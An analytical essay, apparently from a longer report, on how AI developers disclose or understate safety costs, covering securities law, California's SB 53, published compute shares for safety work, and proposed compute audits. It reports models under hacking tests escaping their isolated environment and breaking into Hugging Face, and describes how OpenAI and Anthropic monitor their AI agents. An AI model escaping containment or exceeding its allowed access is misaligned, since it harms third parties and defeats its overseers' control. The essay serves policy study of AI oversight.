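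In its 2023 fundraising slides for investors, Anthropic said it hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best at the time, according to TechCrunch. The company predicted that whoever had the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. TechCrunch reported no separate figure for safety.

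Of the three documents, the deck most resembles what a company deliberately understating safety costs would write, since Anthropic could put a price on training and told investors that speed would be decisive. If that prediction was right, even a few months of extra testing might have left the company too far behind to compete. But the $1 billion for training may have included safety work. The press also saw only some of what Anthropic told investors, who could ask about testing in meetings.

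### What silence can show

None of these documents is known to contain a false figure for the cost of safety. Leaving the cost out is weaker evidence of deceit than a false figure would be, because there is nothing to compare with what the company knew. The company may not even have a figure, since it would have to decide how much to count as safety when work also serves other purposes. Protecting model weights guards a trade secret as well as preventing misuse, and training that makes a model more honest also makes it a better product.

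Investors can also draw conclusions from a company's silence. Suppose they know that safety will cost each company between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and that a company may stay silent but cannot lie. If all companies stay silent, investors assume a cost of 50. Every company with a lower cost then gains by publishing it. The remaining silent companies average 75, so those below 75 publish too, and so on until only the company with the highest cost has nothing to gain by publishing. Investors would then infer that a silent company has the highest cost.

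This reasoning fails if some companies have no figure to publish. Suppose half of them never worked one out, and investors cannot tell which. Companies that know their costs are below about 59 will publish them, and the rest will stay silent. Investors will assume that a silent company's cost is about 59, the average for the silent group. A company that knows its cost is 90 can therefore make it seem much lower without lying. Yet only about 29 percent of the silent companies are hiding a figure, because the others don't have one.

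An investor can learn more by asking a company directly whether it has estimated its safety costs. If the company says it never has, an internal budget could later prove that false. It may instead refuse to share an estimate it admits to having, in which case the investor knows the omission is deliberate.

### Liability under securities law

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares covered by a registration statement can sue if it contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

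The company is liable to buyers even for an honest mistake, so they do not have to prove that it lied. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A successful claim would therefore not prove that the company knowingly understated the cost of safety.

If Anthropic's shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60 because a hidden safety cost came to light, a buyer could claim up to $23 a share. If everyone who bought in the $81 billion sale had the same claim, the total would be about $22 billion. The company could reduce that amount by proving that the price fell for other reasons.

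For the company's lawyers, a broad warning is much safer than a number. "Safety measures may slow our growth" remains true whether the measures cost $10 million or $10 billion, but a forecast of $500 million could turn out wrong, and buyers of the shares would quote it in court. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. Courts may still dismiss a claim over such a forecast if the warnings around it were specific enough, which is another reason to add warnings. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic even listed its own candour as a risk, because opponents in court could quote its statements about the dangers of AI.

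Risk warnings can also mislead investors, and courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies that said something might happen when it already had. This may explain why Anthropic wrote that people have circumvented its safeguards and may do so again, and why it disclosed the training delay rather than just the possibility of delays. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose past events, but not necessarily what those events cost.

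Financial reporting rules do not clearly require companies to disclose what they spend on safety. A company must report its total research and development expense, but there is no standard way to separate safety research from the rest. It must also discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. A developer that knew testing would soon double the time between releases would probably have to disclose it. But if it had $60 billion in annual revenue and expected to spend an extra $200 million on safety, it could argue that the increase, about 0.3 percent of revenue, was too small to be material.

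The law only partly protects companies from lawsuits over the opinions they give investors. If a company writes "we believe our testing budget is adequate", investors can sue if it did not believe this. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that they can also sue if the opinion is misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. The sentence could be misleading if the company's own testers had just said that the budget was half what they needed. A company can avoid this risk by giving no opinion about its budget.

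The law demands less of companies that raise money privately. Section 11 does not apply to a slide deck, because there is no registration statement. Investors can still sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5, but they have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that half-truths violate the part of that rule that covers misleading statements, but that silence alone does not. Anthropic's 2023 investors therefore could not have sued under that provision merely because the deck gave no safety budget. They might have had a case if the company had told them that $1 billion covered all the testing the model needed while its own plan showed otherwise.

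### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot itself repeal a statute.

SB 53 prohibits developers of the models that require the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

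These prohibitions are not limited to registration statements, so they could cover a private pitch to investors. They also address safety work more directly than securities law does. If a developer told investors it had thoroughly tested a model for biological risks while knowing it had skipped half the tests, it might break the law even if the share price never moved.

But a developer could give investors a false safety budget without making a false statement about catastrophic risk. It could accurately describe every danger and safeguard and still tell investors that the safeguards cost half of what it expects to pay. SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects most developers who sincerely underestimate their costs, and a developer accused of doing so deliberately would claim that its estimate was sincere.

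Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If the chance of detection were 10 percent, a $1 million penalty would deter only false statements worth less than $100,000 to the developer. Reputational damage would probably be a stronger deterrent.

A developer can satisfy SB 53 without publishing a safety budget, because its framework has to describe how it assesses and reduces risks, not what that work costs. Broad wording is the cautious choice here too, since a commitment to "appropriate" testing is hard to break. If a developer's framework said that 40 people would test each major model for at least eight weeks, investors could estimate the cost, and the company could not secretly cut the testing to three weeks and still claim to follow its framework.

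## Published figures on what safety work uses

Showing that an estimate was too low requires knowing what the work actually cost. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measurement of the compute that part of their safety work uses. OpenAI was explaining why it had paused some training, and Anthropic was proposing statistics that would let outsiders follow the pace of AI development.

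### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its figures on September 17, 2026, days after Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down together. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how it divides its compute. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

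Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic did not count research that makes models both safer and more capable, or the compute for its safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic therefore called the figure conservative. It added that the share does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model does.

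A company that wanted to look generous would have counted more, so the strict definition makes the figure more believable as a minimum, but a poor guide to how much compute safety work uses in total. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute for research, of which 60 go to pure safety research and 100 to research with both benefits, and uses another 40 units to run its classifiers. It could truthfully report 60 units of safety compute if it counted only pure safety research, or 200 if it counted all three.

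A single week may also be unusual. If safety research uses 60 units every week, its share is 10 percent in a week when all research uses 600 units, but 4 percent when a large training run raises the total to 1,500.

The two reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 took it as safety research's share of AI-driven work, while EconoTimes took it as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. The EconoTimes version seems more likely, because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone setting such a limit would need to know the current share.

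Anthropic released the 6 percent figure more than five weeks before its registration statement, so investors could have read it before they bought shares. The figure and Amodei's claim that a "substantial fraction" of the company's efforts went to AI risks can both be true, though some investors might have thought 6 percent small by comparison. Efforts include staff time and delays as well as compute, and Anthropic's definition excludes much of that compute.

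A more basic problem with using the figure to detect lowballing is that it covers only what Anthropic used. Nobody has published what the company planned to use or what its safety researchers had requested.

### OpenAI's pause and its monitoring system

OpenAI published its figure after two alarming events, which Constantin described in August. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework.

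OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Many other research jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

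The company also widened its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute and can examine the whole sequence of events. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

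OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, though the share varies substantially from one job to another. Inference means running a model, including for its many attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. Constantin reported that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute, so the company has to pay for it.

The 20 percent covers only a small part of what the episode cost. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. Experts estimated that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The delay probably cost more, but the amount is hard to estimate because chips that stop one job can often do another. If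 the chips ran experiments that OpenAI would have needed anyway, the two-week pause may have delayed its models by less than two weeks.

### Had OpenAI planned for these costs?

OpenAI did not say what it had budgeted for monitoring before August, but the changes it described suggest that it had planned for too little. Until then, it had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work, which was its own use of its leading models and their reinforcement learning, and had not monitored every job in which a model could use tools. Suppose it had planned to monitor 100 units of inference and then had to monitor 300. At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring would use 60 units instead of 20, even though the overhead estimate was correct.

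Such a gap reflects a change of circumstances rather than deliberate understatement. OpenAI could hardly have known in the spring that its models would break into another company in July. But its framework already defined a critical level of cyber risk, so the company must have thought a future model might reach it. It could have told its board in advance that a model at that level would require stricter monitoring, and roughly what that would cost. If it didn't, the most likely reason is that it expected models to take longer to reach that level.

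The earlier decision to monitor only the riskiest work could provide stronger evidence. Someone at OpenAI may have estimated the cost of monitoring everything and decided it was too high. If managers had such an estimate and gave the board a much lower figure, the case would resemble the Boeing pilots' silence. No such document is publicly known, and a board that knew the monitoring was partial was not misled about its cost.

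OpenAI's description of the overhead is not neutral either, because after the break-in the company had reason to stress how much it was sacrificing for safety. The 20 percent figure is still useful because it is public and later statements can be checked against it. If OpenAI told an investor next year that complete monitoring adds 5 percent, it would have to point to more efficient detectors or narrower coverage.

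### Why the two percentages cannot be compared

OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are percentages of different things. To compare them, suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute, 600 for research and development and 400 for customers.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | About 6% | About 20% |
| Percentage of what | All research and development compute | The inference compute being monitored |
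| Type of figure | A share of the total | An addition to selected work |
| Work it covers | Safety research with no capability benefit | Automated monitoring |
| Work it leaves out | Research with both benefits; safety classifiers | Alignment research; security engineering; delays |
| Compute for the example developer | 36 units | 20 units if it monitors 100; 60 if it monitors 300 |

The OpenAI percentage could therefore represent less compute than the Anthropic one or considerably more, depending on how much inference the developer monitors. Adding the two would not give a total for safety work, because they come from different companies and even together omit much of that work. Neither figure measures progress on OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence.

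Staffing figures are even scarcer. Only Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute how many full-time safety researchers it had. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work in November, but that figure doesn't show how many work on safety in total. Headcounts may also become less informative as AI systems do more of the work, because a safety team that hands half its work to agents could need fewer people and more chips. IT之家 reported that by August Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

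Anthropic's oversight of its own agents already depends mainly on compute. One system checks actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Staff examine only the 50 or so most urgent, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. If staff read one in 100 instead, they would have to read 1,000 transcripts a week. The staff cost of this monitoring therefore depends largely on how much the company trusts its automated reviewers.

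### Proposals for how much to spend

Several groups have proposed much larger shares. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests minimum allocations of companies' compute. In its example, a company would devote at least 70 percent to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research that outsiders can inspect.

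These two minimums leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including research on more capable models, because the proposal is meant to slow that research. The 25 percent minimum would keep chips away from capability research even if safety researchers could make good use of only 10 percent, so it is poor evidence of how much compute safety research needs.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, calls for the same share, 25 percent, by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's scale for rating models. ptd based the figure on nuclear power, giving 20 to 30 percent as the lower end for the share of a plant's capital cost that goes to safety, and took the midpoint.

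The deadline is based on a comparison of damage. ptd put the worst AI-enabled attack so far at $3–6 billion and the worst nuclear disaster at $700 billion. At the time, the strongest public model was GPT-6 Astra, at 169 points. ptd also assumed that danger doubles with every 5 points. Going from $4.5 billion, the midpoint of the attack estimate, to $700 billion takes slightly more than seven doublings, or about 36 points. Adding those to 169 gives 205.

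Small changes in that assumption move the deadline a long way. The same reasoning would put it at about 242 if danger doubled every 10 points, and at about 191 if danger doubled every 3. ptd acknowledged that the assumption was heavily simplified and inaccurate, and described 25 percent as a politically achievable step that would not be enough. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because a reactor's safety share covers concrete, steel and backup systems, which doesn't imply that AI safety research needs the same share of a company's chips.

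All these proposals exceed Anthropic's 6 percent. But safety researchers have not agreed on how much is necessary, so a company that spends far less than 25 percent can sincerely believe its share is adequate.

### What a model of need has to assume

A more systematic approach starts from the risk a developer wants to avoid and works out how far safety compute reduces it. The economist Li Gan takes this approach in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan's model divides a developer's compute between research on more capable models, safety research and customers, with starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. In the model, total compute doubles every six months, and the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

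In the model, the danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of the risk builds up each month a powerful system is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability, however slow. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk, so that knowledge is worth more the earlier it is gained.

Gan then supposes that a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the developer moves the compute behind those services to safety research, with more of it moved early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

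Gan values customer services by a square-root rule. With a constant cut, losing 11.5 percent of their value means losing about 22 percent of the compute behind them:

1 − (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 0.22.

Applying this to the customers' 45 percent frees about 10 percentage points and raises the safety share from 5 to roughly 15 percent. Gan's preferred policy would vary the share over time, but the rough figure makes the policy easier to compare with the other proposals.

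The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the model's contribution is the size of the reduction. The reduction is easier to see in terms of cumulative hazard, the total risk that builds up over the period, which equals −ln(1 − p) for a probability of catastrophe p.

| Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% → 51% | 1.39 → 0.71 | 49% |
| 25% → 14% | 0.29 → 0.15 | 48% |

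The extra safety compute removes about half the hazard in both cases because of the model's assumption about how safety research affects risk. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimated probabilities.

Gan's model assumes that how fast researchers learn depends on the share of compute they receive, not the amount. A developer that keeps its safety share at 5 percent while its total compute doubles in six months therefore gains safety knowledge no faster than before. If the amount mattered instead, the same 5 percent would support twice as much research by then, and a small share might be enough. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, so two honest developers could reach very different estimates of how much compute their safety work needs.

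In the model, the cost of safety compute also depends on whether the developer takes it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays both better models and the date when the research ends and its chips become available. The delay costs a lot if customers could use those chips immediately, and little if they could not. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers costs less if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the research ended. Below that share, it costs less to slow the research as well.

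The answer can reverse if compute is divided differently at the start. Gan notes that, in its 2026 accounts, one leading developer attributed at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much compute in research, cutting it by a few points causes little delay, and the company loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. If Gan is right, a company like this would be overstating the cost by telling a regulator that more safety research had to come at its customers' expense.

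### How an audit of compute would work

Developers have so far chosen for themselves what to count as safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard way to do it, with outside auditors. Their aim is to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, but the accounts would also record what safety research uses. The process would work roughly as follows:

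1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who ran it. For research jobs, it also records the code and data.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one.
3. A combination of AI systems and people classifies each research job as capabilities or non-capabilities work. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
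4. The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they used.
5. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The conversion in step 2 matters for teams like Superalignment, whose compute was reportedly mostly on OpenAI's oldest chips.

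Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, and non-capabilities research and safeguard classifiers take 4 percent each. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, so a company could say that they take 4 percent of its compute or that they add about 20 percent to the compute needed to serve customers. An investor would probably find the first description more reassuring.

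*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to check both that the company used its visible compute as it claimed and that it has no hidden compute elsewhere. Checking only the company's own data centres would miss work done elsewhere. For example, a developer might use another company's AI models for its research and leave that compute out of its accounts.

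Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false reporting has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be liable for them. Publishing the figures this way would also make the knowledge test easier to apply. An executive who has signed a report of how much compute safety testing used last quarter cannot plausibly claim not to know the figure when asking the board to approve the next test budget.

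The proposal is at an early stage. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they published quickly because the matter was urgent and that they were not very confident in any given detail.

### Relabelling work

A company under pressure to spend more on safety could relabel other work. For example, it might train a model to write better research code and call this preparation for automated alignment research. The description might be sincere, since OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on an AI system that could do research. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. If each team picks the more flattering label when in doubt, the total will be wrong even though nobody planned it.

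Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies cannot evade by redescribing their work. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They note that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but that this would prevent companies from using their remaining compute to improve safety.

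The random sample of projects also gives some protection against mislabelling. If 10 percent of the compute that a company reports as non-capabilities research is mislabelled, the chance that a sample of 30 projects includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance falls to about 45 percent. But the company writes the descriptions, so readers might not recognise a mislabelled project in the sample.

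These precautions are all designed for a company that wants its safety work to look large. The strict definition helps a company that wants that work to look small. Suppose a set of safety work needs 100,000 chip-hours, but 60,000 of them also produce data that makes the next model more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, only 40,000 count as non-capabilities work. Managers who knew the real figure but told the board the work would take 40,000 chip-hours could then point to an audited account that appears to confirm what they said.

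Adding a category for work that serves both purposes would largely solve this problem. A board could then see that safety work needed between 40,000 and 100,000 chip-hours, and a regulator trying to slow AI development could still count the disputed 60,000 as capabilities work.

### Could a 6 percent error hide a 6 percent share?

Dean and Larsen claim that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. How useful such an audit would be for safety spending depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. In their example, where 4 percent of all compute goes to non-capabilities research, it could mean any of the following:

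| If the error is 6% of | Size of the error, as a share of all compute | Possible true share of non-capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 points | 0–10% |
| Capabilities research (64%) | 3.8 points | 0.2–7.8% |
| Non-capabilities research (4%) | 0.24 points | 3.8–4.2% |

Since the proposal is meant to limit capabilities research, the error probably refers to uncounted compute for that research, as a share of either all compute or capabilities compute. Either way, the error could be about as large as the whole safety share, so a company could report 4 percent while using almost no compute for safety research.

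Anthropic's disclosure would be hard to audit for the same reason. In the example, non-capabilities research makes up 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or about 6 percent, almost exactly the share Anthropic published. An audit with this margin of error could confirm that safety research was a small part of Anthropic's research, but not whether it was 1 percent or 10 percent.

Such an audit would be more useful for checking the larger shares that campaigners want. If a company promised and reported 25 percent of its compute, an error of 6 points would mean the true share was still at least 19 percent, far more than developers seem to use now. An audit could also show changes over time, as long as its errors stayed similar. If an auditor missed 3 points of mislabelled work in every report, a fall in the reported share from 12 to 6 percent would still be a real fall of 6 points.

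The logs would be more precise than the totals. An auditor could find out how much compute one set of safety tests had used by looking up those jobs, without classifying all of the company's work. The auditor could then compare that figure with the estimate managers gave the board. After several releases, the logs and estimates would provide the records needed for reference class forecasting.
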